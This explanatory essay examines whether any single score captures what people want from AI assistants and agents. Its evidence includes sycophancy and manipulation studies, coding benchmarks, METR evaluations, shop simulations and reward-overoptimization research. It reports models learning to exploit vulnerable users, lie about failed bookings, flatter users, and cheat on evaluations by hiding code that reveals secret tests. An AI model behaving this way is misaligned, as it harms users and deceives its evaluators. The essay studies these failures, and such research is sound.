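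A made-up example shows why training would teach a model to single out such a small group. Suppose an honest reply gets a thumbs up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. Being honest with everyone gets 78.8% approval, and encouraging everyone gets 11.6%. Encouraging only the vulnerable 2% and being honest with the rest gets 80.2%. The developer sees approval rise by 1.4 points and would probably take it for a modest improvement.

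Standard tests did little to reveal the problem, because the researchers' most harmful models often scored no worse than the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, though no version of this filter worked in every setting. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling.

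The users were simulated and the team wrote in their weaknesses, so the results show that a model can learn to find and exploit such weaknesses in training, but not how common they are. Only the smoking setting comes close to Bob's case, because there the model turned undecided users into people who had tried smoking, enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic. In the other settings, the model mostly told users what they already wanted to hear.

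### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a model with a milder version of this fault on 24 and 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

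The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed on their own.

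Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had reacted well. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The trial measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward and could easily miss the same fault.

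The episode shows that real users' approval can favour a model that its developer, on reflection, considers worse for them. The company withdrew the model within days, so the episode doesn't show whether months of flattery would have changed what people want.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how an AI's agreement affects people who ask it for advice about a conflict. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average.

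The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to a version of the model that treated the person's actions as justified or one that treated them as unjustified. People who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the responses 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. Both groups were about equally likely to describe the model as objective or fair.

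Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version under the same title in *Science* in March 2026. They report three experiments with 2,405 people and still find that a single conversation can make people less willing to repair a conflict.

Training on these ratings would favour the agreeing version. Asking people later whether the advice had been right might not correct this, because the advice had already made them more confident that they were right. However, the second version told people that they had behaved unacceptably, so the difference between the groups could come from that criticism as well as from agreement.

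*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that criticism accounted for some of it.

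Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, in 12 sessions, or used no chatbot. They talked about situations in which approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeing chatbot:

- were closer to being as willing to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale;
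- were less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with other people;
- showed no greater intellectual humility and felt no better understood by the people around them.

The first two effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and the team had classed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Still, participants felt increasingly understood by the agreeing chatbot over the three weeks. They also found its conversations more helpful and felt better after them, so a company that tracked satisfaction after each session would have seen no sign of a problem.

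In another experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels, and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance, so it would rank first on a leaderboard that counted people's choices. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

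### Whom people turn to

Use can also change which adviser people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments and a month-long trial. In the experiments, people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. People who had wanted a human but got an AI also shifted towards choosing an AI.

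In the trial, which the team ran with OpenAI, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would discuss them with a person. They could answer yes to both.

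| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a person, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Every group used ChatGPT, so the randomised comparison between topics is better evidence than the change over the month. But the analysis included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and it relied on what they said they would do rather than whom they actually turned to.

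The shift might be good or bad. Someone who finds that a chatbot listens better than expected can reasonably change their mind, and in the experiments, people's opinion of the AI's emotional support did rise after they had tried it. But before the month began, people may have valued confiding in friends for reasons that a pleasant conversation with a chatbot doesn't address, such as what friends confide in return. The month went well by the preferences people held at the end, but it may have left some of them worse off by the preferences they started with.

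### Shorter horizons, first wishes and later approval

One proposed remedy is to limit how far ahead systems plan, since Bob's system gains nothing by influencing him unless it plans at least three steps ahead. But some influence benefits a system only in the short run. Suppose an honest headline earns a website 8 points a day, while clickbait earns 12 on the first day and 5 on each later day because readers lose trust in the site.

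| Steps planned | Influence Bob | Leave Bob alone | Clickbait | Honest headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 22 | 24 |

With these numbers, no single horizon gives the right answer in both cases. A short one protects Bob but favours clickbait, while a long one favours honest headlines but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of Bob's problem for simple cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, real-time reward favours causing the change whenever the horizon is long enough.

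Both effects matter for actual products. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users eventually tire of flattery, but if they come to like it, the change would reward the model for getting them used to it. Short horizons aren't safe either, since the harm Williams and colleagues found came from training on conversations of only one or two exchanges. They also tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase significantly. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method.

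A second remedy is to hold the system to what the person wanted at the start. People sometimes ask for this, as Alice did. It suits a clear request about a known temptation but works badly for an open-ended goal. Someone who hates exercise and wants to get fitter would get a programme designed for a person who hates exercise, even if six weeks of running would have changed their mind. A developer could let old wishes expire, but would then have to decide how long Alice's instruction should last, a question she would answer differently later.

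The third remedy is to ask people for their verdict afterwards, when they know more. Silver and Sutton rely on this when they use satisfaction to adjust a fitness coach's reward, and it's the natural way to judge advice about a job. Carroll and colleagues think it gives a system even more freedom to influence people than moment-to-moment satisfaction does, because it ignores their earlier objections. Under that rule, the system benefits from influencing Bob even when there is only one step.

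A stricter test would credit the system for a change only if the person would have welcomed it beforehand and still approves afterwards. Bob's change fails because he objects beforehand, Derek's fails because he regrets it afterwards, and someone who asks for Spanish lessons and enjoys them passes. The test is more permissive than ParetoUD, which also takes into account versions of the person who never come to exist. But it still rejects the reluctant piano pupil, and it ignores how well people understood what they were agreeing to. Someone can agree to a friendly daily chat without foreseeing that it might change whom they confide in.

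### Teachers change people too

The best reply to all this is that help is often meant to change what people want. Teachers change what their pupils want to read, and a doctor who persuades a patient to give up smoking has changed a preference the patient may have held for thirty years. Carroll and colleagues accept this, noting that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots. A score that penalised every change in a person would rule out much of the best help that people give one another.

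People usually tell a teacher from a manipulator by how they change what people want. A good teacher gives reasons that pupils can check, mentions what speaks against them, and doesn't mind if pupils disagree or leave. The model that left out the drawbacks of smoking did none of this. Likewise, in the job question, an adviser may change the person's mind by explaining that their pension is safer than they feared. Telling them repeatedly that brave people leave may also change their mind, but it gives them nothing to check.

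Judging the means in this way resembles the role standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. It could allow piano lessons and forbid the conspiracy content without ranking anyone's earlier tastes against their later ones. Carroll and colleagues' model can't easily express this distinction, because a person in it evaluates actions and situations but can't directly evaluate a change in themselves. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such evaluations. For example, a lapsed pianist might not want another lesson but still be glad to have learned.

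One remaining difficulty is that conduct is hard to check at scale, and benchmarks missed the manipulative models. Another is that a system may change people without doing anything a teacher would be ashamed of. Shi and colleagues found that daily personal conversations with ChatGPT made people less inclined to confide in other people, though nothing in their results suggests that it deceived anyone.

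The reply also needs evidence that a given system's influence resembles a teacher's. So far there is little such evidence for chatbots that agree with their users. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the benefits that support from another person tends to bring, such as greater intellectual humility, and didn't find them. Tutoring may well be different, and exams and later courses would make its benefits easier to measure.

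### Asking again after people stop

A trial could test the three positions by including a period without the system. Researchers would randomly assign people to an assistant trained on immediate ratings, one trained on measured results and later feedback, one trained with a rubric that marks down flattery, or no assistant. At the start, people would say which changes in themselves they would welcome. Those with an assistant would judge it after six months, then lose access and judge it again three months later. By then, approval that depended on daily contact should have faded, as Bob's would.

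Silver and Sutton's view would be best supported if the assistant trained on results produced changes that people had said they would welcome and still approved of after the break. It would be weakened if satisfaction rose throughout the six months and then collapsed, or if the assistant did well mainly by lowering people's expectations of their health or friends. Adding more signals to the reward wouldn't fix that, because the fault would be in the feedback that selects the signals.

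The rubric's result would matter most to people who want to build a score. If the rubric reduced flattery for vulnerable users as well as for the average user, and people were still content with their assistant after the break, a written standard could do what ratings can't. If the flattery only became subtler, as it did when the filtered model talked people out of travelling, each correction would have to be followed by another.

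The doubters' case depends on how often people's verdicts before and after a change conflict. If nearly all the changes pleased people both before and after, normative ambiguity would matter only in philosophers' examples and a few dangerous products, and a single score would be safe for most everyday help. But if people who had changed were still pleased months after the break, while similar people without an assistant said they would hate to change that way, the researchers would have two sincere, well-informed verdicts on the same assistant, and more data wouldn't settle which one to train on.

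## Is a finished task a won task?

An assistant that changes its user's tastes can win approval for the change. A coding agent can do this less easily, because a broken program stays broken however much its owner likes the agent. Agents also leave records that anyone can inspect, such as test results and bank statements, so their work looks closer to a game than conversation does. But the owner wanted the program or the money for a purpose, and checking the finished work may not show whether it serves that purpose.

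### What a test suite checks

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that AI companies have used since 2024 to compare coding agents, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as a bug or request that a programmer resolved. The agent gets the original description and the code from before the fix, and it writes a change. A program runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some failed before the programmer's fix and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

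The programmer wrote those tests to check one particular fix, though other fixes may be just as good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed immediately.
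- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One problem came from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covered only one.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

OpenAI chose problems that models found hard, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the faulty problems are about 82 of the 500, and OpenAI considers them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. An agent that solved all the rest would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

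Models nevertheless passed some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem's wording for at least some tasks. A pass could therefore mean that a model had seen the answer in training.

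OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 public problems to be broken, while AI agents supervised by humans put the figure at 27.4%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The best model had passed 80.3% of the problems, so if only 70% are sound, at least a tenth of the benchmark consists of broken problems that the model passed.

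The engineers found that 9.4% of the benchmark's problems were too easy to pass because their tests checked too little. Models can also pass by copying: according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' own change histories. Test suites therefore fail some correct work and pass some incomplete or copied work.

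### What a maintainer accepts

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into the official version. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compares their standards with those of the tests on 18 real tasks from two large projects. Agents often wrote code that worked but was not usable as it stood. Besides faults in the code's main function, METR looked for missing tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems.

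A larger study by METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The researchers didn't tell them which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

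METR doesn't conclude that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better.

The 68% figure matters for the search for a win condition because maintainers rejected about a third of the work that their own projects had once accepted. Changed standards or the lack of the usual automatic checks may partly explain this. But the maintainers also rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. They seem to disagree more about the threshold for accepting a change than about how good it is. That is encouraging for training on such judgements, since training needs a ranking more than a pass mark.

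METR's maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit. OpenAI's engineers looked among the hardest problems for tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers reviewed actual failed attempts, which may have had other faults as well.

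Even a change that passes the tests and pleases a maintainer can do damage elsewhere. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that pass all the tests in their own project but break other programs that rely on it. Running every dependent program after each change is impractical, so the team trained a language model to predict which ones would break. On invented systems that it hadn't seen, the model scored 0.571 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed breakages and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, compared with 0.431 for simply following the known links between programs. The model still misses many of the effects on other people's software.

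### Three scores for one model

Someone also has to decide which methods of finishing a task count. METR (2026) faced this question in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model can keep running.

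GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends on what one does with these runs:

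| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

A hypothetical example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if one ignores the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length are above the model's horizon under the first rule, at it under the second and below it under the third. Long tasks are also scarce, so a few runs can change the estimate a lot.

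Each rule measures something different. Counting a stolen answer as a failure makes sense for a customer who needs working software, because the answer is of no use to them. It is a weaker measure of what the model could do if it worked honestly, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it. Leaving the runs out doesn't solve this, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The question doesn't come up in chess, because illegal moves don't count and both players know which moves are illegal.

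### Work that needs an expert's verdict

Automatic scoring also affects which tasks researchers choose. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's warning that it tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgements. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut work and away from messy real jobs. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may not even agree afterwards on whether a real task was done well.

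In November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

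In GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, professionals write tasks from their own fields, and expert reviewers compare the AI's finished work with a human professional's. OpenAI says that the reviewers judge each solution as a whole, and that this approach takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary. The result is a pairwise win rate, like a chatbot leaderboard's, except that the AI is compared with a human professional instead of another chatbot.

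This kind of score can reward clarity and good judgement, which a unit test can't measure. But it only measures how often the AI's work is better, and leaves out how bad the work is when it's worse. An accountant who writes a clearer report than a colleague nineteen times out of twenty, but invents a figure in the twentieth, wins 95% of the comparisons. The reviewer also judges the document before anyone has acted on it, so Silver and Sutton would call the verdict a prejudgement.

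Companies' records of their own work suggest real but uneven progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Such code seems at least as easy to test as monitoring, so ease of checking can't be the only reason agents do better at some tasks than others.

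### Money as the score

Money puts many kinds of success on one scale. METR has used it to compare agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR estimates how much a person and an agent each have to spend for the same improvement. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which they are equally good value. People spent about $2,500 on each one-percent gain in speed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 a run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

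The contest has a fixed task and a clock, so it is about as close to a game as research gets. Even so, METR had to check the gains carefully, and the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. A person also still decided what to accept, and the contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project.

Profit is the obvious score for a shop. Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in 2025, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. That year, in Project Vend, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small real shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some goods below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. Most of a shopkeeper's mistakes are harder to see than these, because their effects arrive weeks later, mixed with those of everything else that has happened since.

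### Replaying the same quarter

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) addresses that difficulty with SMB Bench, a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler where a model does the buying for 90 days. Each morning the model starts a new conversation with only its own notes as memory. It can search the business records, order from suppliers, and choose whether to cover any shortfall in a customer's order with an emergency purchase at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

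Bad decisions have delayed costs. Sales records don't show what walk-in shoppers would have bought from an empty shelf, so an agent that runs out of stock may wrongly conclude that demand is low. Restaurants that receive less than they ordered later order less. Emergency purchases use up cash that the business needs for its next orders. The simulator calculates profit at the end:

profit = revenue − cost of goods sold − waste − compensation for short deliveries − running costs − expected loss of future orders

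Unsold stock keeps its value only if the business could sell it before it spoils. The last term covers orders that dissatisfied restaurants will probably withhold over the following 28 days. Without these two provisions, an agent could improve its result by mistreating customers just before the quarter ended.

The simulator can also return to any morning and run the rest of the quarter again. If s is the state of the business that morning, and G(s, a) is the quarter's profit when the buyer takes action a, the effect of choosing a instead of b is

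G(s, a) − G(s, b)

Both runs share the same history up to that morning and face the same random events afterwards, so there is no confounding in the comparison. The same comparison is impossible for the person who left their job, because only one of their two futures ever exists.

Bansal and colleagues checked whether agents' failures to act had mattered. They found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, after a bad week of empty shelves, wrote a note calling for more stock. The model then raised its orders in only 8 of them. When the researchers replayed the episodes and placed the orders described in the notes, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

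The same gap between diagnosis and action appeared across the benchmark. In 323 quarters in which restaurants reacted to short deliveries, nine leading models wrote down the connection 69 times but protected all their restaurant customers within three days only 12 times, so an evaluator who graded the agents' notes would have overrated them. Of the 16 models in the full comparison, 3 earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412 a quarter. The best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, and a scripted expert earned $10,795.

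### Training on the difference

The team then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from these replays. They restored a morning between day 60 and day 85 from a leading model's recorded quarter, let Qwen finish the quarter four times, and gave each attempt a 1 if it beat the recorded profit and a 0 if it didn't. The training signal was (R − average) / average, where R is the attempt's score and the average is over the four. In one set of attempts, the recorded quarter had lost $3,632:

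| Attempt | Quarter's profit | Compared with the recording | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$2,725 | $907 better | +1 |
| Second | −$2,883 | $748 better | +1 |
| Third, which withdrew protection from customers | −$3,725 | $94 worse | −1 |
| Fourth, which ran out of cash | −$3,737 | $105 worse | −1 |

If only one of four attempts wins, it gets +3 and the other three get −1 each. If all four win or all four lose, the model learns nothing from them.

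The scoring ignores how much an attempt wins by because a crashed attempt received −$65,000. Compared with that, training on dollars would heavily reward any attempt that finished, even one that did thousands of dollars worse than the recording. In tests on the same starting points, the share of runs completed fell from 100% to 69% under dollar scoring but was 94% under win-or-lose scoring.

The researchers tested the trained model on a business they had kept out of training. Over 12 quarters, it lost an average of $4,495 and the untrained model lost $5,984, while GPT-6 Astra made $1,969. The $1,489 difference between the trained and untrained models has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The change in behaviour was clearer. The trained model withdrew protection from customers about once a quarter, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model, and it lost more than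 $10,000 in one quarter, compared with three.

Keeping that commitment also exposed the model's tendency to hold too little stock. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with GPT-6 Astra's $4,190. It had improved one habit, but profit depended on several working together. Earlier training on a simpler daily score, based on restocking single items, had raised that score but lowered the quarter's profit.

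This is the closest the shop example comes to AlphaZero's method, and it has worked modestly so far. It also depends on a simulator whose programmers decided how restaurants react to short deliveries. They based shoppers' demand on public data and consulted real wholesalers, but nobody can return a real business to an earlier point to see whether its customers would behave the same way.

### From output to value

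In software, a finished task may be several steps away from revenue. Suppose AI tools let a group of programmers write three times as much code, but they release only a third more software and downloads stay the same. They would be writing more than twice as much code per release, and it would be unclear whether users had gained anything.

One explanation is that coding was never what limited releases. If people still have to review, test and agree on each change, faster coding lengthens the queue, and METR's maintainers would probably send back half of the changes. The extra releases might also serve small groups, or users might not have time to try more software. Download counts wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they measure popularity, and a program with forty users may save a hospital a great deal of work.

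A developer could attach a reward at any stage. Lines of code are quick to count but nearly worthless as a measure of success. Passing tests, a maintainer's approval and a release are closer to what the user wants, but each takes longer and depends more on other people. By the time anyone knows whether the software was useful, it is hard to tell which of the agent's changes deserves credit, as it is with advice.

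### The owner's month

An owner who hands a shop to an agent for a month could start by checking the bank balance. In the invented example below, two agents take over identical shops.

| | At the start | Agent A after a month | Agent B after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | £10,000 | £11,000 | £15,000 |
| Stock | £6,000 | £6,000 | £2,000 |
| Owed to suppliers | £4,000 | £4,000 | £7,000 |
| Value of the business | £12,000 | £13,000 | £10,000 |

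B has increased the cash balance five times as much as A, but it did so by emptying the shelves and leaving invoices unpaid. The business is now worth £2,000 less. If regular customers are also likely to spend £5,000 less over the next month, SMB Bench's method would deduct 30% of that, or £1,500, and B would show a loss of £3,500. Better accounting puts A ahead of B, so it solves this part of the problem fairly well.

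Accounting doesn't solve the rest of the problem. The table includes the debt to suppliers but not the wages a supplier couldn't pay because the money came late. If the agent privately agrees with the shop across the road to raise both shops' prices, every figure in the accounts can be accurate while the town's shoppers pay for the better results. If a customer buys the wrong medicine for a child on the agent's advice and never complains, the accounts don't record the mistake.

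The owner also has limits they never mentioned. They might be horrified to learn that the agent had written fake reviews or dismissed the Saturday assistant by text message, but it wouldn't have occurred to them to forbid either. METR could count GPT-5.6 Sol's shortcuts as cheating partly because METR's tasks had rules, while "Run the shop for a month" has hardly any. If the owner wrote a list of rules in advance, it would cover only what they had thought of.

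SMB Bench avoids most of this by limiting what its buyer can do. The buyer can't set prices, write to customers or manage staff, so it has few ways to earn a profit that an owner would object to. If a real owner also let the agent only order stock, profit might be a good enough score. The more of the shop the owner hands over, the more the score leaves out, so someone has to read the agent's messages as well as its accounts.

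### Evidence still missing

Researchers could test the claim that there is no single score by giving fifty shopkeepers the full records of the same ten months of trading, including staff complaints and letters from suppliers, and asking them to rank the months. If the rankings largely agreed, that would show that the unstated limits are widely shared, and a developer could write most of them down. If owners who accepted the same facts still ranked the months differently, each would need an agent trained to a different standard.

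The most useful experiment for anyone building a score would repeat METR's comparison with current models and let the agents revise their work after a maintainer's comments. If the agents then matched human programmers' acceptance rate, a test suite with a round or two of review would be a workable score. The case for this approach would be weaker if agents kept passing better tests while maintainers, working independently, kept rejecting their work for the same reasons.

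Silver and Sutton's case holds only if an agent trained on measured results does well in real shops it has never seen, and if its first-quarter profit predicts how those shops are doing two years later, when suppliers and regular customers have had time to leave. Their case would be weakest if the most profitable agents were the ones that owners dismissed after reading the messages.

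## Does a built score survive training against it?

An owner who reads an agent's messages can dismiss the agent even when its profits look good. Nobody reads most of the answers in a training run, so the score alone determines which ones become more common. Most of the evidence that rubrics and judge models can rank answers comes from answers that models wrote before being trained on the score. Training changes the answers and favours any that the score overrates.

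### One hollow answer in a thousand

Suppose one in every thousand answers a model writes is hollow, meaning it touches on every item in the rubric but helps nobody, and the judge gives each hollow answer a perfect 1. All other answers receive a score equal to their true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. This judge would rank 99.8% of random pairs correctly. Suppose the model then writes n answers to each request and keeps the one with the highest score.

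| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The score rises with every row of the table, but quality peaks at around 30 answers and then collapses. GRPO can cause the same collapse without choosing among thousands of answers at once. At the start of training, about one in sixty groups of sixteen answers contains a hollow one. That answer scores higher than the other fifteen, so training makes hollow answers more likely, and they appear in more groups.

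The judge's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a judge passes bad answers at random with probability ρ⁺ and fails good ones at random with probability ρ⁻, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

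With error rates of 10% and 20%, J is 0.7, and the model mostly learns more slowly. Lv and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test, while with correct rewards it reached 75.9%.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more harmful. Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, used a checker that passed any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When exploiting a flaw of this kind worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to do it.

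### Measured quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for them. The team fitted smaller reward models to its preferences and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and then declined as optimisation continued. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output has moved from where it started, the curve under reinforcement learning is

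R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the gold score is back where it began, and all the benefit of training has gone.

Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length, an obvious feature to exploit, didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

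Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far training can usefully go with a given amount of data. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of them that suit a given request. Once K passes the logarithm, more training can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. Leaving p aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the KL divergence that the data can support but raises the possible gain by only about 40%. The team tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Their gold standard was again a large reward model, so the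 experiment measures how well small models can stand in for a large one, not for people.

### Two judges for the same answers

Rubrics are easier to inspect than a reward model, so they might be harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini graded every training answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, the models also answered questions from a separate test, and both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded those answers. Claude costs twenty times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini, so developers rarely train on such a judge.

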